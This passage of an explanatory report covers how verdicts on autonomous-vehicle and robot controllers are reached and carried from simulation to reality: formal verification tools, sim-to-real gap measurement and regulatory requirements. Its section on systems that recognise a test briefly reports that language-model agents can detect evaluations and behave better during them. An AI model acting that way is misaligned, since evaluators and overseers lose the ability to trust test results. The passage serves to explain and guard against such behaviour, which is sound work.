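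DryVR can therefore miss the late-braking fault. If it treated the whole faulty car as a black box, 20 random traces would have a 99.8% chance of missing the patch, and the learned function would fit them all. The graph can help if the engineer draws it from the actual code. If it allows braking to begin at any time from 0.5 to 1.5 s after detection, it includes the fault, and DryVR could then find the crash. But a graph with the delay fixed at 0.5 s omits the fault, as the equations did.

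DryVR's graphs contain no loops, so each analysis covers a bounded period. But Fan and colleagues give a condition under which safety in one pass through the graph implies safety in any number of repetitions. Within minutes, the tool either verified safety or found a counterexample in all their automotive examples, including emergency braking and lane merging.

### Starting from the equations

Reachability tools use the system's equations to advance the whole set of starting states in small time steps, enlarging the set at each step to allow for approximation errors. Wehbe and Bak note that these methods usually need the differential equations themselves, which rules out most large simulators.

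The 2026 round of ARCH-COMP shows what the tools can handle when given a system's equations. Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026) cover linear systems, in which the rates of change are weighted sums of the variables. Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026) cover nonlinear systems. The last four rows, on systems with neural-network controllers, come from Sasaki and colleagues.

| System | Size | Result in 2026 |
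|---|---|---|
| Heat spreading through a block, linear | 125,000 variables | CORA in 20 minutes |
| The same block on a finer grid | 1,000,000 variables | Unsolved |
| Car following a planned path, nonlinear | 10 variables | 3 of 6 tools, in 32 to 573 s |
| Electricity grid after a fault, nonlinear | 15 variables and 27 algebraic equations | CORA only, in 5 minutes |
| Car following another car, neural network | 5 layers of 20 neurons | All 4 tools, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
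| Quadrotor drone, neural network | 12 variables | CORA in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Pole balancing on a cart, neural network | 4 variables | CORA only, for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking, neural network | 4 variables | Unsolved |

The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. The heat model has a huge number of variables, but it is linear, and each point in the block interacts only with its neighbours. The docking problem has only four variables, but its speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft, and Sasaki and colleagues blame this for the failure to solve it.

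The size of the starting set also matters. One nonlinear benchmark follows seven quantities in a model of enzyme activity. When the organisers made the starting box ten times as wide in every direction, DynIbex took 30 minutes instead of 12 seconds and had to split the box into 64 pieces. JuliaReach took about a second in both cases.

Such differences partly reflect tuning. Geretti and colleagues write that most of the tools need many parameters, which the teams choose for each benchmark. To see how the tools perform without expert help, Althoff and colleagues generate random linear systems that the teams can't inspect beforehand. CORA solved systems with up to 5,000 variables, while JuliaReach solved none with 500 or more.

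KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, reasons about the equations symbolically instead of moving sets forward. In a benchmark on a chemical reaction, it proved in 0.2 s that the sum of three concentrations never changes, for all time and for any reaction rates. The numerical tools needed between 25 s and 107 minutes to bound the same sum for 40 units of time at particular rates. The symbolic method does badly when there is no such simple law. For a pair of coupled oscillators, KeYmaera X proved only a simplified version, covering 0.1 of the required 7 units of time.

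PRoTECT searches for a barrier certificate, a function whose values separate the starting states from the unsafe ones and rule out any crossing between them. It can therefore prove safety for unlimited time without computing the reachable states. It found certificates for the enzyme model in 4.4 s, and they cover all future time, although the benchmark required only 20 time units.

### Neural networks inside the loop

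A neural-network controller makes the calculation harder because the tool has to pass a set of inputs through the network at every control step. Many networks use neurons that output positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Each neuron is either on or off, so a network with 1,000 of them has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on-off patterns, each with its own formula.

Tools enclose the network's possible outputs in a simpler shape, and split the inputs if the shape is too large, rather than checking the patterns one by one. Sasaki and colleagues note that verifying a network is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. The general problem for a whole system of physics and software is even harder because it is undecidable.

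The competition's networks are small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. Tools can handle larger networks in isolation, but in a control loop the network's output affects its next input, and the enclosures grow with each cycle. On the docking problem, CORA's simulations look stable, but its computed set "explodes over time".

How a network is trained affects how hard it is to verify. One benchmark has two controllers that steer a robot around an obstacle. The first was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the second was trained on whole sets of inputs instead of single points. The tool CORA took 412 s to verify the first controller and 2.3 s to verify the second, while another tool, JuliaReach, could verify only the second.

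### Surviving attacks and having a proof

When a tool returns "unknown", simulation may still suggest that the controller works. In the quadrotor benchmark, a drone must reach a target height and stay there, starting with each of its six position and velocity coordinates anywhere within 0.4 of zero. JuliaReach's simulations indicated that the controller was correct, but the tool could prove this only for starting values within 0.004 of zero, which make up a trillionth of the volume of the full starting range.

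CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the full range for the same controller, so JuliaReach's gap came from its approximations and not from a weakness in the controller. No tool has proved the full range for the cart-pole problem. CORA's proof covers 40% of the range in each of four dimensions, or 2.6% of the volume.

Researchers measure a similar gap for image classifiers. An attack is a form of falsification that searches for a tiny change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. Accuracy under attack is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. It is an upper bound on the network's true robustness, since a better attack might succeed on more images. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which a verifier has proved that no permitted change alters a correct answer, and it is a lower bound on true robustness.

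*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which describes a forerunner of the verifier behind CROWN-Reach, reports both the share of images that survived an attack and the share that the verifier could certify. One network classified small colour photographs, and each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. About 65% of the images survived the attack, but the verifier could certify only about 46%. For nearly a fifth of the images, it was therefore unknown whether a harmful change existed. An earlier verifier had certified about a third of the images, so the certified share rose by some 13 percentage points without any change to the network.

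A buyer comparing two networks should check whether each supplier quotes accuracy under attack or certified accuracy, because a network with 65% accuracy under attack may be less robust than one with 50% certified accuracy.

### What the proof takes for granted

Every proof depends on how the model describes the system, and small differences can reverse the verdict. In one ARCH-COMP benchmark, a neural network must swing a pendulum into a target range within 0.5 s and keep it there until 1 s. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified the controller, but immrax falsified it with a run that reached the range too late. The first three tools modelled a controller that updates its command every 0.05 s and holds it in between, as the benchmark specifies. Immrax can only model a controller that reacts continuously, so both verdicts can be correct for their respective models.

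A table of results can hide differences in what each tool proved. Three tools "verified" a problem in which a car follows a planned path while disturbances to its steering and acceleration may vary over time. JuliaReach doesn't support time-varying disturbances, so it treated them as unknown but constant. Its proof therefore doesn't cover a disturbance that pushes the car left and then right.

The verdict can also depend on what a tool assumes about people. In an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the pilot may choose among several accelerations after each advisory. Tools that can't follow every choice may assume that the pilot always takes the middle one, or always the one that brings the plane closer to the other aircraft. CORA verified two of the four starting climb rates under the first assumption and only one under the second. The requirement applies to every sequence of choices,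 and even the second assumption doesn't cover them all.

A specification can also be relaxed until a proof is possible. In the spacecraft rendezvous benchmark, the original speed limit near the target was 0.05 m/s. A counterexample showed that the spacecraft couldn't keep to it, so the organisers raised the limit to 0.055 m/s, and several tools then verified the system. The proofs are valid for the new limit, but somebody who knows the spacecraft has to decide whether 0.055 m/s is slow enough.

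A proof usually treats numbers as exact, but computers round them, and the order of operations can change the result. Ariadne and DynIbex allow for their own rounding errors. PRoTECT's certificate for the coupled oscillators is valid only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁷, and Geretti and colleagues mention numerical instability in the solvers that produced it. Rounding is harmless for the braking car, because even the 256-run proof has a margin of 8 cm, but it matters more when the margin is close to zero. The proof covers rounding in the controller itself only if the model includes it.

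For a self-driving car, the largest omission is usually perception. The networks in the competition receive quantities such as distance and speed directly, and none has more than 12 inputs. The path-following benchmark includes measurement errors, but the position error is at most 0.002 m. A real car estimates distances from camera images or laser scans, and a proof covering this step would need a mathematical description of everything the sensors might record. The proof for the braking car assumes that the car detects the obstacle at least 70 m away. If glare delays detection until the obstacle is 66 m away, a car travelling at 25 m/s stops 1.4 m from it and breaks the requirement, even though the proof is correct.

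## Does the verdict carry over to the physical system?

The proof for the braking car assumes that the car brakes at exactly 6 m/s². No physical car does, so a physical car's results can differ from the simulated ones. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false confidence, where the system passes in simulation but fails in reality, from false alarms, where it fails in simulation but not in reality. False confidence can get people hurt, and false alarms make engineers look for defects that exist only in the simulator.

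Few studies measure how often either error occurs. Lambertenghi and colleagues examined 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception results, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only 8 reported pass/fail results or how often the automation disengaged. A simulator can produce convincing images and still give the wrong verdict, so image comparisons do not show whether its verdicts carry over to the physical system.

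### Twenty-three runs on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, made an early measurement of both errors. They used a full-size car running the open-source driving system Apollo, along with a simulator containing a detailed copy of the test site. The car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and walks on. The search varied when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. The specification required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 m apart.

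About 2% of the 1,294 simulations violated it. The team repeated seven of the simulated cases on the track, where a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Setting up took eight people half a day, and about 25 runs filled the other half.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Violations on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Passed, but similar cases failed | 3 | 10 | 1 |
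| Passed, and similar cases passed too | 2 | 5 | 0 |

One of the five violations in the top row was a collision with the dummy. Three of the eight runs in that row were false alarms, and one of the other 15 runs was a case of false confidence. With so few runs, the exact 95% interval for the rate of false confidence is 0.2% to 32%, and even that range assumes that repeats of the same five cases are independent. The team picked the cases by hand, so neither rate applies to simulations in general.

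The distances are more informative than the counts. In one case that passed in simulation, the simulated car stayed 5.85 m from the pedestrian, but in one track run the real car came within 1.94 m, which is 3.9 m closer. None of the five simulated passes cleared the requirement by more than 3.45 m, so a tester who allowed for a 3.9 m drop could not have guaranteed that any of them would pass on the track. The two simulated failures missed the requirement by only 0.27 m and 0.59 m, so it is unsurprising that some of their track runs passed.

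Part of the difference came from the track equipment, because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. Fremont and colleagues therefore simulated four track runs again with their actual timings. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, a worst-case measure in which a shift of 1 m or a delay of 1 s counts as 1. The simulated paths still differed from the real ones by 5 to 11, while repeated simulations of the same run differed by 1 to 4. The researchers concluded that the simulator was good enough to suggest useful track tests but too inaccurate to support guarantees.

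### One simulator, both errors

Before the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Perception was also the main problem in a newer comparison, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025). The study used two systems to drive a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles. The modular system detects obstacles with a depth sensor and then plans a path. The end-to-end system is a single neural network that turns camera images into driving commands.

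They ran both systems in reality, in a simulator, and in two mixtures of the two. In one mixture, the real car drove on simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, it drove on real sensor data with simulated objects inserted. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or outside the lane.

| System and course | Reality | Simulator | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality |
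|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

On the difficult course, the simulator gave false confidence in the modular system and false alarms about the end-to-end system. In the unfamiliar room, it gave false confidence in the end-to-end system as well. A tester therefore can't correct for this simulator by assuming it is always too lenient or always too strict.

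When given the exact positions of the obstacles, the modular system passed all eight runs in reality and all eight in simulation, so its real failures came from faulty detection. The simulated steering was also inaccurate, with left turns about 45% too tight, but mixed reality reproduced the real number of failures in every row. The samples are small, so eight simulated runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. A model car in a laboratory also may not represent a full-size car on a road.

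The practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* thought a simulator's accuracy depends on its purpose, so one that is adequate for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. If a team tests only its planner in such a simulator, the verdict applies only to the planner.

### Subtracting the gap from the margin

By the margin theorem, a verified verdict carries over to the physical system if the simulation gap is known to be smaller than the margin. The correct braking car's lowest margin is 3.42 m, so if the physical car's distance from the obstacle never differs from the simulated distance by more than 2 m, the physical car keeps at least 1.42 m of margin. If the gap can reach 4 m, there is no guarantee, because the physical car might stop 0.58 m too close.

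At 25 m/s, brakes 4% weaker than the model assumes lengthen the stop by 2 m, and brakes 7% weaker lengthen it by 4 m. Both errors are small for a braking system. With a 4 m gap, a tester could still narrow the claim to cases where the car detects the obstacle at 71 m or more, instead of 70 m. The lowest margin is then 4.42 m, which leaves 0.42 m after subtracting the gap.

The tester measures the gap by running the same inputs in the simulator and on the track, then finding the largest difference between the two traces in each pair. Suppose the largest difference across 299 randomly drawn pairs is 2 m. By the same reasoning as the zero-failure formula, the tester can be 95% confident that at least 99% of further pairs will differ by no more than 2 m. A verdict of "proved" for the model then becomes "statistically bounded" for the physical car.

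The tester could have reached that verdict without a simulator, because all 299 track runs must have met the requirement, and 299 runs without a failure are enough to bound the failure probability at 1%. Measuring the gap becomes worthwhile when the result also applies to controllers that have never been tested on the track.

Comparing the 299 pairs can also miss a rare fault. If the physical car has the late-braking fault and the model does not, there is a 97% chance that none of the pairs reveals it.

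### Measuring the gap one step at a time

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measure a gap between the robot and its model that they can reuse for new controllers. They compare the two over a single time step instead of a whole run.

1. Drive the robot to a random position and give it a random command.
2. Record its state one step later, and compute the state that the model predicts.
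3. Repeat this N times and keep the largest difference.

The theorem gives confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ that a new difference will be no larger than this value with probability at least 1 − ε. The samples must be independent and come from a fixed distribution, but the theorem requires no knowledge of how the robot works.

They tested the method on the Robotarium, a Georgia Tech laboratory with small wheeled robots. In 600 samples, the largest difference between the model and the robots was 0.198, on a scale that combines position and heading. With 95% confidence, at least 99.5% of steps differ by no more than this, and a larger set of 2,400 samples agreed with the bound. They then added random errors up to this size to every step of the model, and tried at least ten sets of controllers in simulation until one had a success probability of at least 99%, at 95% confidence. The chosen controller succeeded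 in all 40 reported physical runs with random obstacles. A four-legged robot, with its own gap measurement and controller, succeeded in all 10 of its runs. Taken alone, 40 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 7%, and 10 such runs show that it is at most about 26%.

The bound covers one step of 0.033 s, but a run can last 200 steps. If 0.5% of steps independently exceed the bound, only 37% of 200-step runs stay within it at every step. The simulated errors are also random, so they partly cancel out. But a robot with a dragging wheel is pulled the same way at every step, and its errors add up even if each one is within the bound. A controller may also spend much of its time in situations that were rare among the random samples. Akella and colleagues expect much of the future work to focus on finding suitable sampling distributions.

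In experiments by Curcio and colleagues, controllers that passed a statistical check in simulation did not always succeed on hardware. One network that had passed the check for the small starting region used early in training failed to stabilise the physical cart and pole. Networks verified for the enlarged region succeeded. The researchers suggest using the size of the verified region as a sign that a controller is ready for hardware, although they compared only a few controllers. The controller with a mathematical proof failed on the physical drone when a powerful fan blew on it. The proof used a simplified linear model that left out disturbances.

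### A gap that depends on the situation

A single bound has to cover the worst case, so it is larger than necessary elsewhere. With brakes 4% too weak, the braking car's gap is 2 m at 25 m/s but only about 0.3 m at 10 m/s. A simulation-gap function, γ(x, u), gives a separate bound for each state x and command u.

Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, use a neural network for γ. They compare a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator at a grid of states and commands, and train the network to stay above the measured difference at every grid point. Let f(x, u) be the next state in the model and f̂(x, u) the next state in the simulator. For each component of the state, the theorem gives

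|f̂(x, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u) + L₁√(εₓ² + εᵤ²) + L₂εₓ + L₃εᵤ.

εₓ and εᵤ are the largest distances from any state and any command to the nearest grid point. L₁ limits how fast the network's output can change, and L₂ and L₃ limit how fast the true difference can change. The 256-run proof for the braking car uses the same argument, but here L₂ and L₃ are only estimated from samples.

The main example is a wheeled robot that can move in any direction. In the Gazebo simulator, the robot hit an obstacle when its controller was designed for the simple model, but reached its target when the controller was designed with the gap function. Along one axis, the network's bound was at most about 0.11 m, but the published constants add 0.2 m for the space between grid points. The total of about 0.31 m is slightly more than the 0.3 m the robot can travel in one step, and most of it comes from the grid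 spacing rather than a measured gap.

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) extends the gap function to simulators with random noise. A controller based on an earlier gap function, which ignored noise, crashed in 44 of 1,000 Gazebo runs from the same starting point. The new method simulates each sampled state and command 1,000 times, and bounds the difference between the model's next state and the simulator's average next state. It assumes limits on how fast these quantities change and an upper limit V on the variance. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of n runs then differs from the true mean by more than δ with probability at most V/(nδ²).

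The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs, and the paper states a guarantee of 95.95%. But the published variance limits and tolerances give about 57% when put into the formula, so at least one printed value is probably wrong. The proof also relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which applies to one state and command at a time. A robot passes through many states and commands on its way, and the proof does not show that the bound holds for all of them at once.

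Even a correct guarantee would cover only the average path, which can avoid obstacles that individual runs hit. The 1,000 collision-free runs are better evidence about individual runs, and they put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the collision probability, though only from that starting point.

Neither gap function involved a physical robot. Both papers use the detailed simulator in place of the physical system, so their results help transfer a controller from a mathematical model to Gazebo. Both leave measuring the gap between Gazebo and the hardware to future work.

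### Correcting many simulations with a few physical runs

A gap bound protects against the largest difference between simulation and reality. An average success rate is easier to transfer, because a tester needs to know only how far off the simulator is on average. Prediction-powered inference estimates this from a small number of paired runs:

estimate = average simulated score + average of (physical score − simulated score) over the pairs.

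Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulations. In 50 other cases, each run both in simulation and physically, it succeeds in 78% of the simulations and 70% of the physical trials. The simulator overstates the success rate by 8 percentage points in these paired cases, so subtracting 8 points from 80% gives an estimated physical success rate of 72%. If the simulated and paired cases come from the same distribution, this estimate is right on average however poor the simulator is, although a poor simulator makes it less precise.

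In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues applied the method to a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. Each trial received a score from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (complete success). With 60 objects tested physically, the 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.187 wide. Adding simulations of the same objects and of 700 others narrowed it to 0.16, saving over a quarter of the physical trials needed to reach that width without simulation.

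The saving depends on how well simulated scores predict physical ones. The correlation between them was 0.72 in that experiment, but about −0.05 for a different controller and easier starting positions, where the simulations did not help. In general, simulations help only if the differences between physical and simulated scores vary less than the physical scores do, which a tester can check on the early pairs. Running more simulations has a limited effect because the 60 pairs determine how precise the correction is.

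The guarantee also requires the extra simulated objects to come from the same distribution as the physical ones. No large collection of matching objects existed, so Badithela and colleagues used 3D models from another library and removed those unlike anything in their own set. The guarantee therefore holds only as far as the remaining models resemble the physical objects.

*Sim2Val* (2025) reports a much larger saving for self-driving cars using control variates, a related method that scales the correction according to the correlation between simulated and real results. For the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, 138 real recordings with matching simulations, plus 781 further simulations, gave as narrow an interval as 807 real recordings alone. The correlation was 0.995, probably because the simulator was reconstructing real drives with the same driving software. Badithela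 and colleagues object that the method's intervals can miss the true value more often than stated because they rely on a variance estimated from few samples. In their tests, the intervals missed more often as they added simulations.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference to delicate robot tasks. It computes separate intervals for the simulated average and the correction, and assigns about 90% of the permitted error to the correction, which depends on the few physical trials.

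All these methods estimate averages, so they are poorly suited to rare failures. If the simulator and the robot agree on pass or fail in all 60 paired tests, they could still disagree in up to 4.9% of cases, at 95% confidence. Without further assumptions, running more simulations cannot show that the physical robot fails less than once in a thousand trials.

### Simulators that generate video

A generative world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict the next camera images from the previous ones and the robot's commands. With such a model, testers can create a scene from a text description or a picture, whereas a conventional simulation takes substantial effort to build. Gaussian splatting, a less radical approach, rebuilds a recorded scene from many small, soft-edged blobs of colour. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* said the technique still has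 difficulty with materials, reflections and objects that change shape.

Developers can validate such a simulator by measuring how closely the statistics of its images match those of real ones. Of the 235 driving studies surveyed by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 18 used such measures. These test only how the images look.

Another check is whether the simulator ranks several controllers in the same order as physical tests do. Badithela and colleagues cite growing evidence that simulated and real rankings agree. However, a simulator can rank controllers correctly and still get their failure rates wrong. If three controllers fail in 1%, 2% and 3% of simulated runs but in 10%, 20% and 30% of real ones, the simulator ranks them correctly but underestimates every failure rate by a factor of ten. Paired runs would reveal this error, and Badithela and colleagues recommend them as a next step for world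 models.

World models can also hallucinate, generating things that are inconsistent with the scene. For example, a pedestrian who walks behind a van might never reappear, or might come out as a different person. A conventional simulator may have the wrong friction, but it stores the position of every object, so a monitor can read the gap to an obstacle directly. With generated video alone, another program has to estimate the gap from the images, and errors in that estimate affect the margin.

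Recordings of ordinary driving contain few crashes, so a model trained on them has little data about the events testers care about most. It may show a car stopping in time simply because nearly all the recorded cars did. This would give testers false confidence, and they could not detect the error from image quality.

### When conditions change after the test

A gap measured in one set of conditions may not hold in another. Suppose the braking car's gap is below 2 m on a dry track, but on a wet road the car can brake at only 5 m/s². From 25 m/s it now needs 75 m to stop, so if it detects an obstacle 70 m away, it hits the obstacle at 7 m/s. If the 299 paired runs were all on dry roads, they don't bound the gap on wet ones.

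The model car's end-to-end system is a real example, since it failed in the unfamiliar room after passing in the room where it was trained. The modular system, which doesn't rely on camera images, passed all three runs in the unfamiliar room.

A new location therefore requires some local data. *X4Val* (2026) looks for ways to reduce the amount needed, and uses Germany as an example of a country where a driving system has had little testing. Its inputs for each scene include the car's speed and acceleration and a numerical summary of the front camera image.

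Engineers can also keep checking the gap between the model and the car after release. The braking car's computer can record how far each stop differs from the model's prediction, and the difference should exceed 2 m in at most about 1% of stops. A higher share would mean that conditions have changed or that the original bound was wrong, and the verdict would no longer apply.

### Systems that recognise a test

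A verdict also carries over only if the system behaves the same way in a test as in use. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests. In the laboratory, a car follows a prescribed pattern of speeds on rollers while its steering wheel hardly moves. The software monitored steering, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and ran the full emissions controls only when these matched a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

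Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the software, because every repeat would have triggered the same low-emissions mode. Researchers at West Virginia University found the high emissions by putting portable measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

A system can also treat tests differently without anyone intending it. A neural network trained on both simulated and real images might learn to drive differently on each, since the two look different. If engineers then keep retraining it until it passes in simulation, they may improve only how it drives on simulated images. Researchers have also found that AI agents based on language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and that some then behave better.

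Engineers can look for such behaviour by changing only the features that could reveal that the system is being tested. For example, they can turn the steering wheel during an emissions test, or replace simulated camera noise with noise recorded from a real camera. If a change that should be irrelevant alters the result, the clean test runs are not evidence about how the system behaves in use.

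## What do regulators and standards require of simulation evidence?

Regulators of self-driving vehicles accept simulation as one kind of evidence among several, and the main texts set no binding failure rate or coverage level for it. Regulators ask the manufacturer for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for the road. Simulation results support some of the argument's claims, and an authority judges whether the argument as a whole is convincing.

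### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules are set out in two texts with closely matching technical content because the countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) also covers countries outside that system, such as the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to start adopting a global technical regulation into national law and must explain in writing if it cannot.

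R185 is not yet in force. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months (by the end of January 2027).

Both texts combine tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads with a safety case, monitoring after release, and checks on how the manufacturer manages safety. A co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The draft GTR sets no single performance figure that a vehicle must reach, according to a law firm's analysis, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The remaining risk must not be "unreasonable", and authorities may require audits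 or further tests.

Coverage is mandatory, but the manufacturer chooses how to measure it. According to the paragraphs quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, the safety case must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind the claim of reasonable coverage of the operational design domain. The assessor checks whether simulation, track and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case. A manufacturer using a weighted coverage score like the one described earlier could therefore raise its result just by choosing different weights.

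Combining coverage from the three kinds of test can also hide how much of it depends on the simulator. If simulation covers 95 of 100 scenario types and track tests cover 10 of the same 95, the combined coverage is 95%, but the only evidence for 85 types is simulated. An assessor therefore also needs the coverage figure for each kind of test.

In the paragraphs of R185 that Foretellix quotes, real-world testing is one of the three sources of evidence. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes beyond those paragraphs when it claims that under the regulation "miles driven is not evidence".

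Manufacturers must also show that their simulation tools are credible. A late amendment to the GTR, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires them to document the purpose and limits of each simulation toolchain. According to a European Commission explanatory proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, assessors may also use simulation for their own confirmatory tests, as long as the tests stay within the toolchain's scope. But if the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, an error in its physics can affect both sets of results.

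Work on a second phase has begun. In papers from October 2026 listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom notes that some of R185's requirements have no matching instructions for assessors, and the European Commission lists open questions about credibility and testing. Japan wants to examine systems in which a single AI model does all the driving, partly because their behaviour can be hard to reproduce. Counterexamples from such systems may therefore be harder to confirm by replay.

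### What the EU requires

The EU has had its own rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that drive themselves within a fixed area, along a fixed route or in a car park. It contains some requirements precise enough for a monitor to check. When another vehicle cuts in, for example, most automated vehicles must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is at least

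v/12 + 0.25 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in m/s. The formula assumes braking at 6 m/s² after a short delay. At a difference of 60 km/h it gives 1.64 s, or a distance of about 27 m. The rule applies in all weather, provided that the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 s before it cut in. If a car can brake at only 5 m/s² on a wet road, it hits the other vehicle with a speed difference of about 7 m/s. A simulated run like this would be a counterexample for any vehicle whose operational design domain includes rain.

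Simulation can contribute to approval but cannot be its only basis. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, such as lane keeping for at least five minutes and braking for a pedestrian who crosses at 5 km/h. The regulation recommends simulation mainly for scenarios that are hard to stage on a track or in traffic.

The pass and fail criteria must work for every safety-relevant combination of conditions in the operational design domain, so the claim is as broad as that of a proof, but the evidence is a finite set of tests. For untested conditions, the manufacturer must demonstrate "to the satisfaction of the type-approval authority" that the vehicle remains safely controlled. Extending the test results to these conditions therefore depends on the authority's judgement, whereas a proof would use a Lipschitz bound.

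The rules on simulation tools are much more detailed. Among other things, the manufacturer must

- store every version of the toolchain that produced data for approval, and trace each result to its simulation set-up;
- list the scenarios used to validate the tools, with the limits of their parameters;
- justify the permitted difference between simulated and real results;
- measure the variance of any random model and make it possible to repeat a run exactly.

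The last requirement addresses the flaky simulators described earlier by letting an assessor replay a failure. But the manufacturer proposes the tolerance for the simulation gap, and a tolerance suitable for a lane-keeping test may be far too large for a near miss. The authority also must not substitute its own judgement of the simulation team's expertise for the manufacturer's.

The regulation's only overall failure rate is in a footnote, which suggests that an "indicative" criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation "could be considered" and allows manufacturers to use other measures. Supporting that figure at 95% confidence takes about 30 million hours without a death, by the zero-failure formula. Ten thousand simulators running in real time would need about four months to complete those hours, and the bound would apply only to simulated traffic. Minimum coverage thresholds are also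 optional.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (March 2026) added rules for automated valet parking, where a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The EU had limited driverless vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type per year, and it is lifting that limit for valet parking first. The new rules require the car to avoid colliding with anyone or anything in its path.

No moving car could meet that requirement if it were taken literally. With the braking assumed in the cut-in formula, a car at 30 km/h needs about 8 m to stop, so a search that is allowed to place a pedestrian 3 m ahead will find a counterexample immediately. The verdict therefore depends on which pedestrian positions the input space includes, and the approval authority has to decide this when it sets the pass and fail criteria.

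### Qualifying the simulator

ISO/PAS 34506:2026 is meant to provide an internationally agreed way to judge whether a driving simulator is trustworthy. None existed until November 2026, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Experts from the University of Warwick and Transport Canada led the work.

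The scheme qualifies a virtual test environment at three levels: its performance, its development process, and its use. In the braking example, performance would include how closely simulated stops match stops on a track. The development process would include how the programmers checked the braking model, and use would include whether testers applied a dry-road model to wet roads.

Manufacturers can use a qualification to support an application under R185, but it does not replace the regulation's requirements. Wayve, a self-driving company that contributed to the document, hopes it will come to cover the latest simulation methods.

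Qualifying a simulator does not show that a campaign included enough scenarios. Even if a simulator qualified at all three levels and reproduced the car's faulty braking perfectly, the 496 whole-number tests would still miss the fault.

### Which verdicts these texts accept

None of these texts uses the terms "unfalsified", "statistically bounded" and "proved", so the classification below is an interpretation of what they ask for.

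| Text | Verdict it accepts | Who bears the remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| R185 and GTR 26 | Unfalsified, if the safety case explains why the tests are sufficient. A statistical bound or a proof can support the case, but neither is compulsory. | The manufacturer has to monitor the vehicles and report problems. Road users are exposed to any failures that the tests missed. |
| EU 2022/1426 | Unfalsified in the physical tests, plus an argument that risk is no higher than with human drivers. The manufacturer may use a statistical bound for this. | On approval, the remaining risk is "deemed to be acceptable". The manufacturer stays responsible for safety over the system's lifetime, and road users are exposed in the same way. |
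| ISO/PAS 34506 | No verdict on the vehicle, only a qualification of the simulator. | Whoever relies on the simulation results. |

The EU rules apply the comparison with human drivers both overall and to each safety-relevant scenario, so a manufacturer cannot offset more crashes with cyclists against fewer on motorways. However, a bound for each of 50 scenario types needs about 50 times as many runs as one overall bound at the same level.

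### Does approval move the uncertainty to the road?

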